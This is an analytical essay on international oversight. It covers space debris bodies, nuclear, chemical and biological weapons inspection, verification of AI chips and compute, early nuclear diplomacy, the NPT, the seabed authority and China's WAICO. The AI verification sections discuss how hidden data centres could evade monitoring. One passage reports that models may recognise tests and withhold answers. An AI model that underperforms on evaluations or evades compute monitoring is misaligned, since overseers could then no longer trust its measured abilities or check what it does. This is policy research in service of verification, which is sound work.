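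In June 2026 the expert group's members still couldn't agree on even that minimal recommendation. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes a session in which the working group on sustainability also failed to settle its work plan. Delegates argued over terminology after the United States rejected the phrase "developing countries", which China and others insisted on keeping. The full committee could not adopt its report, and so had no agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, which holds the chair, was to try to resolve the deadlock before the UN General Assembly took up the subject in October.

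The UN's shortage of money made things worse. The session lost a day, and some documents arrived only on the last afternoon, which left delegations that don't work in English very little time to read them. The April symposium had no interpreters, so its organisers translated the main points with AI and asked volunteers to check the translations.

The committee also failed to decide whether to hold UNISPACE IV, a large UN conference on space proposed for Vienna in 2027, the sixtieth anniversary of the Outer Space Treaty. Austria offered a substantial sum, but not enough to cover the cost. The document list in UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026) shows that Italy's proposal went from ten co-sponsors to thirty between two versions of the paper. The United States, China and Russia did not co-sponsor it.

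The much smaller IADC has done better. Its members include the American, Russian and Chinese agencies, and despite the tensions between their governments, they revised the debris guidelines in 2025 and handed the chair to China in 2026. A British delegate told a COPUOS subcommittee in February that industry doesn't take part directly, to keep the IADC impartial (United Nations' *Outer Space*). However, the IADC's members discuss measurements and good practice, and none has to give anything up by agreeing. They might find it much harder to agree on how many satellites each country may have.

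### How much the guidelines have changed

Operators behave better than they used to. They now bring down more than 65 percent of spent rocket stages in a controlled way, up from about 10 percent ten years ago. In geostationary orbit, between 85 and 100 percent of satellites retiring in the past decade tried to clear the orbit, and 70 to 90 percent succeeded.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement the guidelines caused. Geostationary operators often need an old satellite's slot for its replacement, so they would clear many slots anyway. In low orbit, almost 90 percent of constellation satellites now fly low enough to fall within 25 years on their own. But companies also choose low orbits because signals arrive sooner and each satellite can serve a smaller area, which lets the constellation carry more traffic. ESA links part of the improvement to the constellations. Results are worse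 where compliance is a burden and brings the operator no benefit. Of satellites heavier than a tonne that have retired since 2020, only 57 percent will leave low orbit within 25 years.

The guidelines probably made national rules easier to write, because regulators could copy a standard that the world's main space agencies had already accepted. Without them, American, French and Japanese operators might now face quite different requirements. That is a real achievement for a committee with no powers. But the guidelines worked through regulators who could refuse a licence, so their success is better evidence for guidelines backed by national law than for purely voluntary ones.

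Voluntary guidelines did not stop China and Russia from testing anti-satellite missiles. China's space agency already belonged to the IADC when China destroyed its Fengyun-1C satellite, and Russia had accepted the UN guideline against deliberately creating long-lived debris well before its 2021 test. An international agency might not have stopped the tests either, since both governments regarded them as a matter of national security.

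Some of the remaining gaps also don't require an agency. Agreeing on a right-of-way rule is mostly a coordination problem, like the telegraph standards, because every operator gains from knowing who will move. The main operators could adopt a rule themselves, and governments could write it into licences later. A fund with a small staff could arrange the money and the owners' permission needed to remove old wrecks. The strongest case for a body with real authority is a limit on the total risk in each band of orbits, since each national regulator sees only its own part of that risk. At first, such a limit would mainly have to bind the United States and China, which are building the largest constellations.

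## Whether an international body could check compliance

A limit on the number of satellites would be fairly easy to check, because radar and telescopes can detect most of what is in orbit. They cannot show what happens inside laboratories and data centres, so states that agree to limit that work need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. Without it, a government that would gladly stop if its rival did can only guess whether the rival has stopped.

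Experience with weapons treaties suggests that checking compliance depends heavily on what inspectors can measure or observe. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and they were able to watch states burn or neutralise their chemical weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to build them and lets the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear work. Under these checks, called safeguards, the state first declares its nuclear material and facilities and gives the agency the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material enters, is kept and leaves.

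The operator then keeps a record of its stock. The amount at the start of a period, plus what arrived and minus what left, should equal the amount at the end. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, count fuel rods and containers, measure the radiation from some of them and send a few samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether somebody has opened a container but don't prevent it.

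Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because a few microscopic particles can reveal work that the operator never declared. In 1992 North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times.

To judge how large a loss matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect such a loss within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, within three months if it is in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium.

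Accounting works best for things inspectors can count. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in liquid. A 1 percent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. At such plants, inspectors have to rely much more on cameras, sensors and their own constant presence.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

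In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. But thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors didn't visit. The agency learned how far Iraq had got only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors much wider access.

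Accounting can reveal that material is missing from a declared stock, but not that a state has an undeclared one. The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997 to address this. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its production of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and take samples. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that the states causing most concern can therefore decline the most intrusive inspections.

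### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, years after the underlying violations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has still not let inspectors see the plant or return to any of the bombed sites. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors went only to the undamaged power station at Bushehr (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)).

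Iran's uranium is the larger worry. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's latest estimate, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the bombing began, and that the agency can't establish the stockpile's present size or location. Iran had enriched this uranium to up to 60 percent, so it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to check the stockpile for seventeen months.

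The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran cites security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme.

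Iran is in the wrong legally, but the case also shows how bombing to enforce an agreement can undermine inspection. The strikes wrecked most of Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also caused the agency to lose track of the uranium. Strikes hit nuclear sites again in a second war that began in February 2026. A government has a reason to keep inspectors out if it thinks their reports might help someone choose the next target.

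### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Member countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors checked the stocks and watched the destruction plants, in person and by camera, until the United States destroyed the last of its weapons on 7 July 2023. The destruction finished eleven years after the final deadline, but no earlier treaty had eliminated a whole class of declared weapons under international inspection.

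Checking that nobody makes new chemical weapons is harder, because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both pen ink and mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Plants that handle more than a set amount must declare it and accept inspections. A company may cover up equipment that would reveal trade secrets, as long as it can show another way that it is following the rules. This "managed access" helped win over the chemical industry.

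Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, at short notice. The accused state can't refuse, although three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council can block a request they think is abusive. No member has ever requested one. A state that did might have to reveal how it got its information, and if inspectors found nothing, it would look foolish while the state it accused would look innocent. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably less each year that nobody requests one.

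Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration, and its investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out sarin and chlorine attacks after Syria joined. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW said in 2025 that, besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. As in Iraq, inspectors had much more success with what the government showed them than with the rest.

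### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva. The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

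From 1995 to 2001 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own research on defences. The first objection was strong. A bacterium that divides every half hour could have 280 trillion descendants a day later if the nutrients lasted, so inspectors could not ignore amounts below some threshold, as they can with the "significant quantity" used for nuclear material. Inspecting equipment would not settle the matter either, because tanks used to grow a vaccine strain can be growing a weapon a week later.

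A working group took up the problem again after a review conference in December 2022. It was supposed to finish by the end of 2025, but governments had not agreed on a verification system by then. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. Better analysis might help investigators spot suspicious purchases or outbreaks, but they would still need permission to enter laboratories.

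### What there is to measure

Checking compliance has worked best when a weapon needs a scarce material, the places that handle it are hard to hide, and states can tolerate the inspections. AI hardware meets some of these conditions, but AI software meets almost none of them.

| | Scarce ingredient | Visible facilities | Inspections that states accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Mostly, though Iraq hid some | Regular visits to declared sites, and wider access in most states |
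| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients, but many are common | Stockpiles are, small laboratories aren't | Routine visits with managed access |
| Biological weapons | None | Weapons and vaccine plants look alike | None |
| AI chips | Advanced processors | Large data centres are | None yet |
| AI models | None, since anyone with the files can copy them | None | Voluntary tests |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many express doubt that inspectors could monitor software, and several therefore propose controlling chips roughly as the IAEA controls uranium. The comparison is imperfect because chips give off no radiation for a detector to pick up.

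New AI chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies can make them or the parts and machines they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

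Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but it has identified the buildings that hold only 15 percent of them, partly because it looked only at large sites. If 1 percent of the total went undeclared under a treaty, about 200,000 chips would be missing from the count. Inspectors would have to search for these mainly at the start of an agreement, since later chips would already be on record.

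Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller data centres are harder to tell from other buildings, and they employ fewer people who might reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

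Simpler checks could start with exported chips. A trusted computer could send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also suggests asking buyers to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a buyer has secretly passed on 5 percent of its 10,000 chips, a request for 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Governments could use these export checks to learn what works before depending on it for a treaty.

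### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors inside a declared data centre would need to tell forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. They would also have to watch constantly, because at the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' proposal, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in under three hours.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. The first is security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do. The second and third use separate devices, one reading the data that passes between chips and the other measuring things like power use. The last three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

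One method that combines several of these works much like nuclear accounting:

1. The company records the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model during training.
2. Inspectors pick some stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust.
3. If the results don't match the snapshots, the record is false.
4. Inspectors compare the total declared work with the electricity the chips used. A large gap suggests that the chips were doing something else as well.

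Parts of a system for checking compliance exist, but not yet in a form that would stop a determined government. Baker and colleagues think that someone could probably get around the chip-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness. Physical inspection and rough checks of power use are possible now, while meters inside chips and proofs of how a company trained a model still need basic development. By one estimate Ansari cites, full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A program that recognises AI training from power and network use was 95 percent accurate, but nobody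 has systematically tested such programs against people trying to fool them.

That kind of testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of the repeat-and-compare method on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in the idea's success. The paper also describes a test bed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

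Ansari thinks the hardware only needs to meet the standard of an IAEA seal, which has to reveal tampering but not prevent it. States will also worry about secrets, since one data centre may hold a company's models, its customers' files and military work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of every chip. States may find this easier to accept, and it could become a form of managed access, but military sites would still be a problem.

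### Measuring what a model can do

Rost's main objection to an "IAEA for AI" is that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while tests of an AI model can show that it has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If inspectors ask a model a thousand questions about making a virus more dangerous and get no useful answers, the model may not know, the inspectors may have asked badly, or the model may have recognised the test and withheld answers. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised tests with an accuracy of around 80 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

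At least one property of a model, its pretraining loss, is easier to measure. This is a score for how well the model predicts text before its later training, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

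Supporters of inspections can answer that the IAEA measures a country's nuclear material rather than testing whether its bomb would explode. An AI inspectorate could likewise measure computing power and leave others to assess what finished models can do. This is a good answer, but it holds only if the relationship between computing power and danger stays stable.

### Why compute limits weaken

Researchers keep finding better ways to train AI models, so a given number of computing operations produces a more capable model every year, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous today as they were in 1970.

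Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that such algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and outside estimates had typically been too high. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under four months. So a site of about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find might be able to train such a model, if its owners knew how.

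A day later, backslashN (2026) wrote on the forum LessWrong that these figures were really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most", and that Anthropic's largest models may well have taken more.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Where the true rate lies in that range matters a great deal. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today. The table gives the number of H100s that could train an equally capable one in four months.

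| Years from now | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 170 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 3 |
| 4 | 120 | Less than 1 |

On these assumptions, sixteen H100s, the number Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, would be enough after about six years at the slow rate but only nineteen months at the fast one. The chip-based mechanisms that need the most development might not be ready by then.

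### Can inspectors keep up?

The simplest response is to keep lowering the compute limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using capability tests to decide when to lower it. If a new model matches last year's best with a fifth of the compute, the limit could also fall to a fifth of its previous level. The tests would only have to compare models, which is easier than proving one safe. Lowering the limit keeps the rule up to date, but each cut brings more and smaller sites under inspection, and inspectors are least likely to find the smaller ones.

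Governments could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors could check for forbidden methods by reviewing the code and data used in training runs on monitored computers. They couldn't do this in a secret data centre. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly. He also notes that fairly few people can advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. Monitoring researchers would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

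The table may also exaggerate what a small group could do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>20</sup> only 1.1 times as efficient. A hidden cluster would then get only part of the efficiency gains measured at the largest companies.

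Finding better algorithms also takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limiting the compute companies use for research might therefore slow algorithmic progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their chips and that independent auditors check the reports. In its example, work on making models more capable falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that cheated could use up to 26 percent for this work, still far less than 66 percent. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it already plans to let outside evaluators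 monitor figures of this kind.

Several imperfect checks can add up to a good one. If each of Baker and colleagues' six layers had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, together they would expose 88 percent of violations. But a hidden data centre would escape all three chip-based layers, and the other three would expose only about 66 percent of such violations. That might deter a government that feared exposure, but not one that expected to win the race before anyone could react.

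Inspections would also have to begin before anyone trained a model that was too dangerous to use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a handful can run it afterwards. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive. Barnett doubts that a government could ever prove it had deleted every copy. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, it let the IAEA check its accounts of the uranium afterwards, but a model contains no comparable material for inspectors to measure.

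## Whether the most powerful states would accept limits

Inspectors can only check a state that has agreed to let them in, and the states with the most advanced technology usually have the least reason to agree. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand nuclear energy over to an international authority, but the offer failed. In 1957 states created a much weaker agency, and in 1968 they agreed on a treaty that let five powers keep their bombs.

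### The plan of 1946

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last and how to use it, and President Truman listened to both sides. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War until September 1945, believed that the scientific knowledge behind the bomb would spread anyway. He thought that negotiating with the Soviet Union while conspicuously holding the bomb in reserve would only make the Soviets build their own. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, thought the United States had earned its monopoly honestly and that the Soviets respected nothing but power.

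In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its technical advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March. They concluded that inspections alone would fail. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, so if every country ran its own reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the plutonium.

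The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb fuel. Countries could still do research and use small amounts of nuclear material supplied by the authority. This would make cheating much easier to recognise, because uranium mining by anyone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would then gain no lasting advantage, and the seizure would give other countries some warning.

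The advisers were too optimistic in hoping that "denaturing" nuclear fuel would make it useless for bombs, which later turned out not to work well for plutonium. But their main idea was clever, because it meant checking who was mining uranium instead of trying to judge intentions.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. The version he presented to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 called for swift punishment of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch reasonably worried that a great power could otherwise break the treaty and then block the response. Acheson and Lilienthal opposed the change. If the Soviet Union built bombs in defiance of the treaty, punishing it would mean war, and the other powers would decide whether to fight whatever the voting rules were. The clause therefore added little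 deterrence and gave the Soviets a strong reason to refuse the plan.

### Who gives up what first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a different plan. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would separately discuss how to check compliance. Baruch's plan put controls first and the destruction of American bombs last.

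Each plan would have put most of the risk on the other side. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs, about nine in all, without knowing whether the Soviets were building their own. Baruch's would have required the Soviets to stop their bomb project and show foreigners their mines and factories, while the Americans kept their bombs until they were satisfied with the controls. The United States also went on testing, and exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll seventeen days after Baruch's speech.

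The Soviets had other objections. America's allies held most of the votes in the UN, so the Soviets expected them to dominate the authority too. The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted. An authority that owned mines and power plants would also have had a say in how the Soviet economy developed.

Negotiators can sometimes get around the problem of who goes first by dividing an exchange into small steps. Suppose each side gives up something it values at 6 and the other values at 10, so that both gain 4 from a completed deal. If one side concedes everything first, the other can take its 10 and give nothing. If they make the exchange in ten equal rounds, a side that cheats saves only 0.6 and loses 0.4 for every round still to come, so it gains nothing by cheating until near the end. The last rounds need some other incentive, such as a benefit that continues only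 while both sides comply. Without one, cooperation may fail in the earlier rounds too, because both sides expect cheating at the end.

The concessions of 1946 were hard to divide in this way. A country cannot take back the knowledge of how to build a bomb once it has shared it, or hide a factory again once inspectors have mapped it. Giving up the last few bombs also matters much more than giving up the first few, since a country with three bombs has an enormous advantage over one with none. AI concessions may be a little easier to divide. Sharing training methods would be just as irreversible, but two governments could agree to pause large training runs for three months and renew the pause only if both had kept to it. Neither would then risk more than three months of progress, provided each could detect cheating within that time.

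At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had effectively failed, since the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council, although talks continued until 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Was agreement ever possible?

Some historians doubt that any American offer would have worked. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, right after Hiroshima. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives little reason to think Stalin would have given it up in return for a promise from Washington. It is also hard to imagine his police state letting foreigners run its uranium mines, as even the original Acheson-Lilienthal plan required.

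Others, including Melvyn Leffler and David Painter, have questioned whether the American offer was a real attempt to cooperate. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. The philosopher Bertrand Russell welcomed the plan at first but later thought that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would reject.

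Both accounts could be right. I think abolition was probably out of reach under Stalin, but the Americans did little to find out. It is harder to say whether a smaller step, such as a freeze on testing, was possible, because neither government seriously tried it.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons from the episode for AI and other technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's existence, but the support may be shallow or cynical. A government can endorse international control because it expects the other side to refuse and take the blame. They also think secrecy probably did harm. Very few people debating the plan knew how many bombs the United States had or how much uranium existed elsewhere, which determined how long the monopoly could last. General Leslie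 Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, while some leading scientists expected three or four.

Zaidi and Dafoe think technical experts can play a critical role, but only if they understand politics. Oppenheimer and his colleagues shaped the proposal, then lost control of it when Baruch took over. Public opinion helped the cause of cooperation, but it was poorly informed and easy to manipulate. Governments improvised more than they followed a strategy. These lessons come from one case, with an unusually brutal dictator on one side. But they are a good reason not to read too much into the 2026 endorsements of international AI oversight, because a leader who calls for oversight may still reject the written terms.

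### The agency and the treaty that states accepted

President Eisenhower tried something much less ambitious in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had bombs too, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to give up any weapons. Soviet officials pointed out that spreading reactors would also spread the means to make bombs, but they eventually joined the negotiations.

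The result was the IAEA. Its statute took effect in July 1957, once eighteen states had ratified it. These had to include at least three of the five countries the agency most needed, which were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Its board reserved seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. The uranium bank was little used, because countries preferred to buy directly from suppliers, and at first the agency could inspect only what a state had agreed to submit. Both superpowers joined an agency that owned almost nothing, whereas Oppenheimer's authority would have owned the mines.

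In the 1960s the superpowers began to worry more about other countries getting nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb, and the United States did not want allies who could start a nuclear war on their own. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968.

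The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. These five promise not to help others get the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire it and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five nuclear-weapon states must agree to any amendment, so the other members cannot vote to remove their status.

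The bargain is unequal, but it gave most states something they wanted. A country without the bomb usually gains more from its neighbours not having one than from starting a local arms race. Some also had the protection of a superpower ally. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. China and France joined only in 1992, long after they had built their arsenals, when the treaty required them to give up very little.

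The promise to disarm has been the weakest part. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), the last arms pact between Russia and the United States, New START, expired in February. Trump wants a new one that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, and the other two are thought to have more than 5,000 each. A common ceiling at China's level would require Russia and the United States to scrap nearly nine-tenths of their warheads, while a ceiling at their level would allow China to build over 4,000 more.

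Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

### An authority for an industry that did not exist

Governments designed the seabed regime in nearly the opposite way. In the 1960s, mining companies became interested in potato-sized lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor, beyond any country's waters. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating this seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Poorer countries liked the idea, because otherwise the few countries with the technology would take the best sites.

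The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created the International Seabed Authority to license seabed mining. A company would have to survey two sites of similar value and let the Authority keep one. The Authority would have its own mining business, the Enterprise, and companies could be required to sell it their technology. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

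President Reagan refused to sign. His administration objected to the forced sale of technology, the production limits, and a procedure that would let other members later change the mining rules without American consent. Several other industrial countries stayed out for similar reasons.

In 1994 a new agreement gave the objectors most of what they had asked for. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory technology sales, and required the Enterprise to start through joint ventures. It also let groups of states with a common interest block decisions in the Authority's Council, and guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined. Most of the other holdouts then joined. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the US Senate has never held a full vote on the convention. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 can block one even if all 100 vote.

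Meanwhile the United States kept its own 1980 law for licensing seabed mining. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under that law, and within a week The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Authority's head objected that no state may act alone on the international seabed, and the United States replied that it never joined the convention.

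The Authority may still have some influence, because its members are not supposed to recognise claims to minerals mined outside its rules. That could deter foreign shipping firms and smelters from working with a company that mines without its approval. But the Authority can't stop an American company that uses American ships and sells to American buyers.

The Antarctic Treaty is a counterexample to the obvious lesson that governments should not create an authority before the industry exists. In 1959 twelve states, including both superpowers, agreed to keep Antarctica free of military bases and put their territorial claims on hold, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining there before anybody had started. Those limits applied equally to all the rivals and required each of them to give up little at the time. The seabed convention, by contrast, called for the countries with the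 technology to share it, along with profits that nobody had yet earned. An early agreement on AI safety would resemble the Antarctic one if it only ruled out things that no government was yet doing, but it would be closer to the seabed convention if it required the leading companies to hand models to everyone else.

### What the United States left and China founded

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, 31 of them connected to the UN. They included the UN climate convention and the IPCC. American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect later that month, and the country is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of December. The United States remains in the IAEA, ICAO and the telecommunication union, and it keeps its Security Council seat. It has mostly stayed in bodies that give it a strong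 position or that do technical work American companies depend on.

The other great powers share some of this dislike of outside authority. Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that he, Xi and Putin would discuss protecting their sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations". He named the International Criminal Court, to which none of the three countries belongs.

China has moved towards founding institutions. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters there. The signatories included Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Indonesia and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most Southeast Asian countries also signed. By November China counted 38 founding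 members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the United States was not among them.

According to an article-by-article review of the agreement by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, WAICO's purposes are to develop AI for everyone's benefit, expand cooperation, give poorer countries better access and address risks together. It covers only civilian AI. Its tasks include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. None of this involves inspecting laboratories or penalising members.

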